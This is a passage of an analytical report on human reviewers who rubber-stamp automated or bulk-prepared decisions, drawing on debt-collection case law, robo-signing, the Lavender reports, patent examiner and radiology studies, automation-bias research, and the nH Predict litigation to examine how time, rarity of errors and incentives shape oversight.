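American courts have examined very quick sign-off most closely in debt collection cases. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) bars debt collectors from making false or misleading representations, including falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. Courts have drawn from it a doctrine of "meaningful attorney involvement", under which a lawyer who signs a demand for payment implies that he has considered that debtor's case, and the signature is deceptive if he hasn't.

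The leading case is Clomon v. Jackson, which a federal appeals court decided in 1993. A collection agency sent about a million letters a year on behalf of a magazine publisher, including one to Clomon about a debt of $9.42. The letters carried Jackson's letterhead and a printed copy of his signature. Jackson, the agency's general counsel, had approved the form letter and the computer procedure that filled it in, but he never looked at the individual files or letters.

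The court held that the letters were misleading. An attorney's signature implies that he has formed an opinion about how to handle that debtor's case, at least if the letter doesn't indicate otherwise, and Jackson had formed none. On the court's reasoning, approving a procedure, like approving Cigna's list of codes, doesn't make a signature on each result truthful, though it may be a sensible use of an expert's time.

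Jackson spent no time on review. In Nielson v. Dickerson (2002), another appeals court considered a lawyer who did look at nearly all the debtors' data, for perhaps a few seconds per account. He checked for gaps and errors but did not judge for himself whether the debts were valid. The court called this a "veneer" of compliance.

Bock v. Pressler and Pressler extended the doctrine from letters to lawsuits. Midland Funding had bought a credit-card debt of about $8,000 owed by Daniel Bock, and it hired the New Jersey law firm Pressler and Pressler to collect it. Midland sent the firm Bock's details electronically. Software then checked whether he was dead or bankrupt, among other things. Staff who weren't lawyers checked the file and used a standard form to generate a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit.

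The complaint then went to Ralph Gulko, the firm's lawyer responsible for approving such complaints in New Jersey. One of his screens showed the complaint and the other a summary of the data with any warnings. If everything matched, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his electronic signature. On 20 October 2011 he reviewed 673 complaints and rejected 10, an override rate of 1.5%. He had the file on Bock open for four seconds.

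Judge McNulty (2014), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, did not object to the automation, writing that the FDCPA "does not mandate drudgery". But he held that a signed complaint is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it, and has also made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. Gulko had done neither. The complaint first claimed that Midland now owned the debt, but nobody at the firm had read Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement that supposedly transferred the debt.

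Pressler objected that its complaint was true. McNulty considered this beside the point, because the misleading part was the implication that a lawyer had been involved. The doctrine therefore doesn't require a debtor to prove that a careful lawyer would have found a mistake. A four-second review isn't unlawful in itself, either. McNulty noted that he might have given the time less weight if Gulko had learned the contents of the contract or the transfer agreement some other way.

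If Gulko worked eight hours, then by the capacity formula he had at most 43 seconds for each of the 673 complaints. At four seconds each, he would have finished in 45 minutes. He could have worked about ten times more slowly, though 43 seconds is still very little time to read a credit-card contract and trace who owns a debt. On an average day he reviewed 300 to 400 complaints. Reviewing 350 complaints at ten minutes each would take about seven full-time lawyers. Pressler told the court that its standardized method was its "secret sauce" in the competitive business of debt collection.

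Two federal regulators supported Bock on appeal. They argued that filing a complaint amounts to a claim that a lawyer has helped review the allegations and is reasonably knowledgeable about them, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015). The appeals court never ruled on the four seconds. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler LLP*, Judge Rendell (2016) sent the case back because the Supreme Court had just decided, in *Spokeo v. Robins*, that people can't sue in federal court over a violation of a procedural right unless they have suffered a concrete injury.

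Judge McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that Bock met this test because the FDCPA gives debtors a substantive right not to be misled. He re-entered the judgment. The parties had already agreed on damages of $1,000, the most the statute allows without proof of actual loss. After the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a collector's breach of the FDCPA doesn't automatically give the debtor standing to sue. A person who receives a complaint that no lawyer has read may therefore have to show how it harmed them, which is hard if the debt was real.

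### Foreclosure affidavits and the Lavender report

The word "robo-signing" became common in the United States around 2010, when the public learned that mortgage company employees had been signing foreclosure affidavits by the thousand. Lenders used these affidavits in court to get permission to take people's homes. The signers swore they personally knew the facts of each loan, but many hadn't read the files. Several large lenders suspended foreclosures while they re-examined their paperwork, and state and federal authorities later reached settlements with the industry.

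Robo-signers were people. If an employee signed 400 affidavits in an eight-hour day, they would have at most 72 seconds for each. That might be enough time to check a name and a balance against a screen, but not to learn a loan's history. As with Gulko's complaints, the debt could be correct even when the signer falsely claimed personal knowledge of it, because many of the homeowners really were behind on their payments.

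In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an online magazine run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used in the war in Gaza to identify suspected militants as bombing targets. Its sources, six Israeli intelligence officers, said that staff often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing an attack, mainly to check that the person Lavender had selected was a man.

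The army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists. It described its systems as tools that help analysts, who must examine each target independently. This conflicts with the magazine's account of what the analysts did, and outsiders have little means of checking which is right. All six officers were anonymous, so readers can't check their roles or tell how typical their experience was. The practice is less likely to be invented because several people described it, but "about 20 seconds" is still a recollection, and it may leave out checks by other people before or after. The magazine's account also can't show whether volume forced the pace without the number of targets each officer handled in a shift.

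### What the recorded rates have in common

The times differ in quality as much as in length.

| Document or decision | Who or what prepared it | Recorded time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search warrants in Utah | A police officer, using a template | Median of 3 minutes 3 seconds | System timestamps, in de Figueiredo and colleagues |
| Complaint against Bock | Software and office staff, using a form | 4 seconds | The firm's computer records, in McNulty |
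| Cigna's PxDx denials | Software that matched two codes | Average of 1.2 seconds | Company documents, in ProPublica's article |
| Lavender targets | Software that selected people | About 20 seconds | Anonymous officers, in +972 Magazine |

Only Cigna's reviewers and, if the report is accurate, the Israeli officers were approving decisions that a machine had proposed. Pressler's case is mixed, since software did much of the checking and form-filling but staff decided whether a claim should go ahead. The Utah judges and the foreclosure signers handled documents that people had prepared quickly enough to deliver them in bulk.

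Speed is a poor basis for ranking these reviewers because their tasks differed. A Utah judge had to read a page or more of facts and decide whether they amounted to probable cause, while Gulko compared a few fields on two screens. Three minutes may be too short for a complicated search, even if four seconds is enough for Gulko's comparison. We also can't tell from the rates whether people check a machine's work less carefully than another person's, because each group reviewed a different kind of case.

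These examples show that reviewers can sign off very quickly without AI or, as in the warrant hearings in the 1985 study, even a computer. In each example, the reviewer received a finished document that needed only a signature, and approving it took much less effort than investigating it. Automation makes such documents easier to produce, which increases the number of cases in the capacity formula. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't by itself make any of them read the file if they already work well below their limit, as Gulko and Cigna's medical directors apparently did.

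## What reviewers miss when time is short and errors are rare

Tom Pell approved the refusal of Rita Dunne's claim, although her file contained a notice showing that the refusal was wrong. He may have had no time to open the notice, or he may have seen so many correct refusals that he no longer expected a wrong one. He may also have read "resigned" on the screen and assumed the matter was settled. Extra staff would fix only the shortage of time. Pell might also have decided that opening attachments wasn't worth the trouble, but that would be a problem with his incentives.

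Researchers have mostly studied time pressure, rarity and deference separately, often in tasks with no machine recommendation, such as examining patents or looking for a letter on a screen. Applying their results to sign-off therefore takes some guesswork.

### What extra seconds buy

People who answer faster usually make more mistakes because they have gathered less evidence. Psychologists call this the speed-accuracy trade-off. Extra time typically helps a lot at first and less later. In sign-off, accuracy also improves in steps, because reviewers can see some errors only after opening a document, which takes time.

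In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 recommendations are wrong. Suppose 15 of these rest on a misread date, 25 give a reason for leaving that an attachment contradicts, and 10 repeat an employer's mistake that nothing in the file contradicts.

| What Pell does | Time per claim | Wrong outputs he could catch | Highest possible detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the dates | 20 seconds | 15 of 50 | 30% |
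| Also reads the attachments | 100 seconds | 40 of 50 | 80% |
| Also phones the employer | 11 minutes 40 seconds | 50 of 50 | 100% |

If the agency gives Pell 60 seconds instead of 20, he may compare the dates more carefully, but he still can't finish reading the attachments. Increasing his time from 100 seconds to five minutes gains him almost nothing unless he can also make the call.

In the earlier example, Pell caught 15 of the 50 errors, as many as he would catch by checking only the dates. His agency's workload left him an average of up to 101 seconds per claim, just enough to read the attachments too. If he had that much time and still caught only 15, lack of time doesn't explain why he missed the other 25.

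### Patent examiners and radiologists in a hurry

The largest body of evidence on review time comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether an invention qualifies for a patent. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2017) tracked individual examiners through successive promotions. Each promotion cuts the time allowed per application by 10 to 15%, so examiners at the top have about half as long as those at the bottom. After promotion, examiners scrutinized applications less and granted more of them.

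The data covered 1.4 million applications, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). Examiners at level 14 of the federal pay scale had a 29% higher grant rate than those at level 7. Frakes and Wasserman tracked the same people over time, so the difference can't be due only to lenient examiners winning more promotions. But promotion also brings seniority and experience, and tracking one person doesn't by itself separate their effects from the effect of having less time for review.

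The conclusion that the extra patents are invalid also depends on examiners with enough time getting the answer right on average. If hurried examiners were merely less strict about trivial defects, some of the extra grants would be harmless.

Patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so the examiner has to find a reason to refuse it. Frakes and Wasserman argue that an examiner who runs out of time before finding one may grant a patent that he should have refused. Similarly, Pell will approve a recommendation unless he finds something wrong with it, so a shortage of time should produce too many approvals rather than random mistakes in both directions. Patent examiners spend 19 hours on an average application, so even reviews that sound generous can be too short.

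In a 2015 pilot study, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal and pelvic CT scans at their normal speed and another 12 of similar difficulty twice as fast. They made 6 major misses in 60 readings at normal speed (10%) and 16 in 60 at double speed (27%). Four of the five did worse when hurried. If we treat the readings as independent, a 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

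Evidence from everyday practice is less alarming. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London teaching hospital in which speed appeared to contribute less to errors than other human and technical factors. Radiology Business's *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that Muroff and Berlin warn against generalizing from experiments with a few radiologists and a few scans.

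The two results may be compatible. In a working hospital, some radiologists are fast because they are good or because they get easier scans, so comparing fast and slow colleagues can hide the cost of hurrying. The pilot study made each radiologist read faster than usual, which is closer to what happens when an institution doubles its reviewers' caseload.

Machine assistance can also save time without an obvious loss of accuracy. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), another pilot study, researchers used GPT-4 to write draft reports and planted one to three errors in half of them. Working from the drafts cut the average reporting time from 573 to 435 seconds, with no statistically significant difference in clinically significant errors. A pilot study can easily miss a real difference, so this is weak evidence that the drafts were safe. The radiologists also still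 spent more than seven minutes on each case on average, saving about a quarter of their time, whereas a doctor who approves a claim in 1.2 seconds saves nearly all the time a review would take.

### When almost everything is correct

A reviewer with plenty of time may still miss an error because errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed people displays of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs and asked whether each contained a tool. People missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also answered "no tool" much faster when tools were rare.

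People who seldom find a target seem to give up a fruitless search sooner, even when they are free to keep looking. They may also need more convincing that an odd-looking shape is a target. Their expectations matter as well as their eyesight. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes work by Schwark and colleagues, who falsely told observers that some of their correct "absent" answers had been misses. Such feedback can lead people to find more of the rare targets.

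Later researchers have found the same pattern many times. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted these 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. So a reviewer who is good at finding common errors may still be poor at finding unusual ones. Pell might reliably notice misread dates but almost never notice that the program had merged the records of two workers with the same name.

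Professional training doesn't remove the effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that researchers have found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers. The targets these professionals look for are rarer than those in most laboratory studies. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

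Automated decisions may well go wrong more often than that, but the effect doesn't require extreme rarity. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of displays or fewer. Nevada's contract for unemployment appeals would permit one wrong draft in ten. But reading a ruling is quite different from looking for a shape, so the 40% figure can't be assumed to apply to Nevada's referees.

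Some of these misses are slips of the hand. An observer who has answered "no" fifty times in a row may press the key again before taking in the screen. In one experiment, people who could correct their last answer caught many such mistakes, and the experimenters doubted that rarity generally causes high miss rates. Where slips are the problem, reviewers need a way to take back an approval before the letter goes out.

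Reviewers also miss some errors because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays each. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for some participants and in 50% for the others. After one in four displays, the researchers asked whether the participant had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the effect of rarity on misses.

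Dewis and colleagues hesitate to conclude that mind-wandering fully explains the misses. Some of their statistical models fitted the data almost equally well, and many earlier studies point to other causes. They randomly assigned people to rare or common targets, but they couldn't randomly assign mind-wandering, so tiredness may have caused both the wandering and the misses in some participants.

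People miss some targets even when they are focused and targets are common. *Error-prone states in visual search* (Wolfe and Choi, 2025) reports that people looking for a T among Ls reliably miss 5 to 10% of clearly visible targets. The misses seem to be largely random, since missing a T once tends not to change a person's chance of missing it when the same display returns. A second look should therefore catch most of them. A second look would help Pell much less if he never opens attachments, because he would skip the closure notice again.

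When errors become rarer, reviewers may miss a larger share of them but fewer in total. At Wolfe and colleagues' miss rates, observers viewing 1,000 displays would miss about 35 of 500 tools when tools are common, but only 3 of 10 when they are rare. An agency that makes its program more accurate will probably send out fewer wrong letters, even if its reviewers become worse at catching the remaining errors. But it shouldn't assume that reviewers who caught most errors before the program improved will still do so afterward.

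### Taking the machine's word for it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. In their classic 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explain both this bias and complacency about automation largely in terms of attention. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the EU's AI Act explicitly names the bias.

Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that result from it. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. Pell makes an error of omission if he approves a fraudulent claim that the program missed, and an error of commission if he follows the program's recommendation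 to refuse Dunne's claim despite evidence that the claim is valid.

Deference differs from a lack of time because the recommendation itself causes the reviewer's mistake. If Pell would have found the closure notice in the same 100 seconds when given Dunne's file without a recommendation, then the program has made him worse at his job. Time pressure can also increase deference. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people rely too much on decision aids when they are hurried or the task is complex.

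Reliance may also grow with use. Spatola describes experiments in which aids led to greater reliance over time when they gave people direct answers instead of helping them deliberate. People who had come to rely on an aid were then less able to detect even obvious errors in its guidance. His article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its size. In The Parliament Magazine, another group of researchers reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor algorithmic advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

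*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, the researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well. The result was stranger than simple deference, although it is sometimes taken as further evidence of it.

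About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest used a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI's overall grades for two applicants differed by two points, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The Commission's summaries stress different parts of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) wrote that overseers largely ignored the AI's advice, while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed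 that they were equally likely to follow it whether or not it was fair.

The advice still affected decisions. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those advised by the discriminatory AI favoured men. A reviewer who overrides good and bad advice at the same rate can therefore override a machine often and still fail to stop the harm he is there to prevent. An agency that looked only at his override rate might think he was exercising independent judgment.

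However, the experiment is a poor test of whether people can spot a machine's mistakes. The discriminatory AI predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91–92% against 84.5%), and most participants would have earned more by always following whichever AI they had. The discriminatory AI's recommendations were objectionable because they used gender and nationality, not because they picked weak applicants. Someone who followed them may have noticed the discrimination but preferred the money, or put the employer's interests first, as participants said in later interviews they would.

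Experienced reviewers may start by judging every case themselves, even when they have little time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with grading experience 82 student answers that an AI had already marked, and 20 minutes to check them, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this unworkable and frustrating, and later favoured checking a subset, such as answers with full marks or none, where they expected the AI to do worse.

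Faas and colleagues didn't measure how many errors the graders caught, so we can't tell from their workshops whether selective checking is better. But the workshops suggest that a shortage of time changes what people check as well as how carefully they check it. Some graders considered choosing the answers that were easiest or most fun to mark. One looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded, but felt bad about taking marks away from students. Another cared mostly about students the AI might have failed unjustly, and so would catch the opposite kind of error.

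### The call screeners who did better

The best evidence in this report that people can correct a machine in a real workplace comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone phones the county's child-welfare hotline, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, or send it for investigation. In August 2016 the county gave workers a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20, based on the risk of harm-related events such as a child's removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation "mandatory", though a worker could still decline it with a supervisor's approval.

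The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some of the tool's inputs to be miscalculated, often as zeros, so workers had been seeing wrong scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the correct scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the county introduced the tool.

Workers screened in 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that shouldn't have had the label. They did better when the score shown was too low. Among cases showing a score from 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Later investigations supported these decisions. The agency offered services to the family in more than half of the screened-in cases whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the other screened-in cases in that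 range.

The workers did take the tool into account. Before it arrived, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But they missed many errors. They sent 57% of the wrongly labelled cases for investigation, and outside the highest scores they showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high. Some of the wrongly labelled cases may have deserved investigation anyway, because a recalculated score is still only a prediction, though a better one.

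The workers may never have realized that a score was wrong. They could have formed their own view of a family and given the score only some weight. That is enough to pass the counterfactual test for rubber-stamping, because their decisions reflected the facts even when the score was wrong. A reviewer who can work out the correct result independently doesn't need to diagnose the program's fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the workers' success. The workers could use what the caller had said. They also had access to the county's records and time to check them, and those records showed a family's history correctly even when the tool had counted it as zero. The workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers wonder whether people hired later would do as well. Cigna's medical directors, by contrast, reportedly saw no patient records.

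Two other differences seem important. First, the tool gave workers a number and left the decision to them, whereas Pell gets a finished refusal with a draft letter. The number came without an explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or might have led workers to trust the list and stop opening the records. Second, workers screened in about 45% of reports, so they had little chance to fall into the habit of giving the same answer, unlike someone who approves 98 cases in every 100.

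The researchers studied past decisions and couldn't vary these conditions, so they can't say which mattered most. That would be useful to know, because letting Pell open the employer's records might cost little, while giving new staff a year of practice without the program would cost a lot.

### Would more time be enough?

More time should help a reviewer who knows what to check but doesn't have time to check it. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling patent examiners' hours would lower the overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog. The patent office hasn't tried this, so the estimate is a projection from existing differences in hours, but it suggests that examiners would make good use of much of the extra time.

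People miss more targets when targets are rare, and slowing them down doesn't by itself fix this. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list earlier attempts to make people search more thoroughly. Some experimenters forced observers to wait before answering, and others used eye-tracking to show them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at yet. Neither method eliminated the extra misses. Mixing known targets into the task did help Becker's participants, probably because targets no longer seemed so rare.

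Dewis and colleagues' results suggest one reason why waiting fails. When the display contained no T, people whose minds had wandered took slightly longer to say so than people who were concentrating. If that also happens with case files, some of the longest review times in an agency's logs will come from reviewers who weren't concentrating. If a rule required Pell to keep each file open for two minutes, Pell could spend that time daydreaming and then make the same decision as without the rule.

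Extra time is unlikely to reduce deference much either, unless the reviewer uses it to examine information other than the machine's summary. The Allegheny workers had time, and they also had the caller's account and the county's records to examine.

These studies don't establish a safe minimum review time. The CT experiment compared only two speeds, patent examiners need hours, and participants in Becker's first experiment took about three seconds to decide that a display contained no target. An agency can at least work out a lower limit for its own cases by timing a competent person as they open and read the documents that would reveal an error. In Pell's case, this took 100 seconds.

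## When approving without looking pays the reviewer

Tom Pell could have plenty of time for each claim, know exactly where the program goes wrong and still decide that opening the attachments isn't worth the effort. He would have to make that effort on every claim, but if he approves a wrong refusal, Rita Dunne loses the money and he may never hear about it.

Economists worked on this problem before anyone applied it to software. They were thinking of bosses who approve whatever their subordinates propose.

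### Formal and real authority

Formal authority is the right to make a decision, and real authority is effective control over it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) used this distinction to explain why people at the top of an organization often control little of what it does. A board can overrule its executives, but the executives usually know more, so the board tends to approve what they propose. Pell has formal authority over Dunne's claim, but if he signs whatever the program outputs, real authority lies with whoever designed the program.

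In the model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an agent proposes one. Both can make an effort to find out which projects are any good. The principal's decision depends on four quantities:

- B is what she gains from the project that is best for her.
- α (alpha) is the share of B that she gets, on average, if the agent's favourite project goes ahead instead. It equals 1 if their interests match perfectly.
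- e is the chance that the agent is informed and so has something to propose.
- E is the chance that she learns the facts herself. She chooses E by deciding how much effort to make.

If the principal is informed, she picks her best project and gets B. If she isn't, she approves the agent's proposal, because it is worth something to her on average and a blind choice of her own could be disastrous. Approving without looking is therefore worth αeB, and learning the facts adds B − αeB to that. She should keep making more effort until the last bit costs her as much as it brings in:

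(1 − αe)B = marginal cost of effort

The marginal cost is the cost of raising E slightly, and it increases with E because she finds the easiest facts first. Suppose B is 1 and the marginal cost equals E. With α and e both at 0.5, she chooses E = 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. With both at 0.9, she chooses E = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. She therefore checks about a quarter as much when the agent is better informed and has interests closer to hers.

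A heavier workload makes each bit of effort more costly. If the marginal cost doubles to 2E, both values of E fall by half.

| α and e | E at the normal workload | E when effort costs twice as much |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Both 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.095 |

Aghion and Tirole also let one principal supervise several agents, with a burden that depends on her total effort. If she has ten agents like the one in the bottom row, her probability of learning the facts about each proposal is only 0.019.

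At the normal workload, the reviewer is better off in the bottom row, even though she has given up most of her control. Her expected gain, net of effort, is 0.83 there, compared with 0.53 in the top row. The agent has real authority when he is informed and she isn't, which happens 73% of the time in the bottom row and 12.5% in the top row.

Urgency also encourages her to approve without investigating. In another version of the model, she can delay a project while she investigates, but the project becomes obsolete after a fixed time. Suppose a day's work would at first give her about a 10% chance of finding the facts. By the paper's formula, ignoring interest, she should immediately approve any project that will be obsolete within 10 days if α is 0.5, or within 90 days if α is 0.9.

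The model fits sign-off imperfectly. A program has no interests, but its designers gave it an objective, and α can stand for how closely that objective matches what the reviewer wants. The larger difference is that a human agent works harder on proposals if his boss is unlikely to overrule them. Overload therefore has a benefit in the model, and Aghion and Tirole conclude that the best-run organization always has some of it. But the program at Dunne's agency skips attachments whether or not Pell opens them. The people who maintain it might well take more care if they expected him to find their mistakes, as taxpayers do when they expect an audit. For a reviewer of machine output, then, overload does the harm that the model describes and probably brings little of the benefit.

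### When one look is worth the trouble

For a single case, the reviewer's choice comes down to a simpler rule. Looking pays him if

error probability × detection rate × loss he bears > cost of looking

Suppose that 2% of outputs are wrong, that a ten-minute review catches 70% of the wrong ones, and that each wrong output the reviewer lets through costs him $500. A review is then worth 0.02 × 0.7 × $500 = $7 to him. If his time is worth $90 an hour, the review costs him $15, so he is better off approving without looking. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a review is worth $35 to him, so he is better off looking.

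Agencies can apply the rule to each step of a review separately. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, opening the attachments took Pell another 80 seconds per claim and could reveal 25 errors. At the same $90 an hour and $500 per error, this step costs $2 per claim and is worth up to $12.50. Phoning the employer took another ten minutes per claim and could reveal 10 more errors, so it costs $15 and is worth up to $5. Pell should therefore read the attachments but not phone the employer. A manager who considered only whether the full review was worth nearly 12 minutes would have missed this.

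The rule has an odd consequence when the machine improves.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Value of a review | Does the reviewer look? | Errors that get through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $35 | Yes | 30 |
| 4% | $14 | No | 40 |
| 2% | $7 | No | 20 |

Cutting the machine's error rate from 10% to 4% increases the number of wrong decisions that take effect, because the reviewer stops looking. The reviewer would make the same choice even if they caught every error when they looked, so the effect doesn't depend on people's tendency to overlook rare targets.

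If $500 is the whole loss from an error, the change is still an improvement. At a 10% error rate, the reviews cost $15,000 and the 30 remaining errors cost another $15,000, for a total of $30,000. At 4%, there are no reviews and the 40 errors cost $20,000. Reviewing every case on principle at the lower rate would waste money.

The conclusion reverses if most of the loss falls on somebody else. Suppose a wrong refusal costs a claimant $5,000, while the reviewer still loses only $500. At an error rate of 4%, reviewing 1,000 claims would cost $15,000 and save claimants $140,000, but the reviewer's own costs and savings haven't changed, so he doesn't look.

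His share of the loss may be far smaller than that. Pell probably suffers only if Dunne appeals and wins. Cigna expected 5% of patients to appeal its bulk denials. If the same share of wronged claimants appeal, and each reversal causes Pell trouble with his manager that he values at $500, an error costs him $25 on average. At a 2% error rate, a review is worth 35 cents to him, the value of 14 seconds of his time.

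A second signature doesn't necessarily help. Aghion and Tirole consider several principals who share the gain equally, each hoping that another will do the work. With α and e at 0.5 and the same costs as before, two principals each choose E = 0.27, and the chance that at least one of them learns the facts is 47%, compared with 75% for one principal alone. Two can do better than one if the cost of effort rises very steeply for each person.

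Naito points out that an institution can respond only to the errors its reviewers detect. This makes the rule hard to apply honestly, because it requires an estimate of the error probability. Reviewers who stop looking report no errors, so a manager who relies on their reports will conclude that the machine has become nearly perfect and that looking is even less worthwhile. Naito also argues that where errors can do severe harm, the number of failures matters, not the rate. If a program's error rate halves while its caseload triples, its mistakes harm 50% more people.

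### A target tied to the machine's answer

So far the reviewer has had no reason to look, but his employer can also give him a reason not to act on what he sees. Cigna's scorecards counted the cases each doctor cleared, which rewards speed. A target that treats the machine's answer as the right one also discourages the reviewer from disagreeing with it.

The best-known example involves naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group subsidiary that manages care after hospital stays for members of Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of Medicare. Its program nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others in a database and estimates how long the patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. In 2023, the health news site STAT reported on internal documents about the program. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, STAT claimed that managers had set clinical employees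 a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. Employees who missed the target risked discipline, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a post on a blog critical of the industry.

For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. The target presumably applied to an average over many patients, so a short stay could balance a long one. But an employee who allowed several patients extra days would have to offset them with shorter-than-projected stays for other patients.

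A target like this changes when it is worthwhile for the reviewer to look, because correcting an error now costs him something too. If each correction costs him $300 in missed targets, he gains only $200 by catching a $500 error. At a 10% error rate, a review is then worth $14 instead of $35, just below its cost. If a correction costs him more than the error does, he has no reason to look even when looking is free, because he wouldn't act on what he found.

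UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict decides anything. Its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of reviewers. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but may not refuse it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who are physicians. The company maintains that only these physicians refuse coverage and that they judge each case by Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. According to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, an Optum spokesperson told the trade publication that the tool is a guide to the help a patient may need and that the lawsuit over it has no merit.

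If that is accurate, no physician rubber-stamps nH Predict's estimate, but the reported target could still matter earlier in the process. According to the memorandum, coordinators use the program to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, though the schedule is still up to their clinical judgment. At each review, a coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a medical director. A coordinator who had to stay within 1% of the projection would have a reason to refer the case at about the projected date, however the patient was doing. The physician might then review it conscientiously, but the program would have influenced which patients faced that review and when.

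### The Lokken lawsuit

The parties in Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, a proposed class action filed in Minnesota in November 2023, dispute whether anything like this happened, among other things. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that his insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

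In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims proceed. The company's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the plaintiffs can try to prove that it broke this promise by using nH Predict. Their argument is much the same as that of the patients suing Cigna over the words "by a Medical Director".

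The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (9 March 2026) requires the company that bought naviHealth to hand over documents dating back to November 2017 about the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. The company must also produce documents on the savings it expected from the purchase, but it may withhold the source code of the nH Predict program. The court left open whether nH Predict decides coverage.

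The same order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests a connection, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as a program. We can't tell from the increase which of these caused it, let alone whether a target did.

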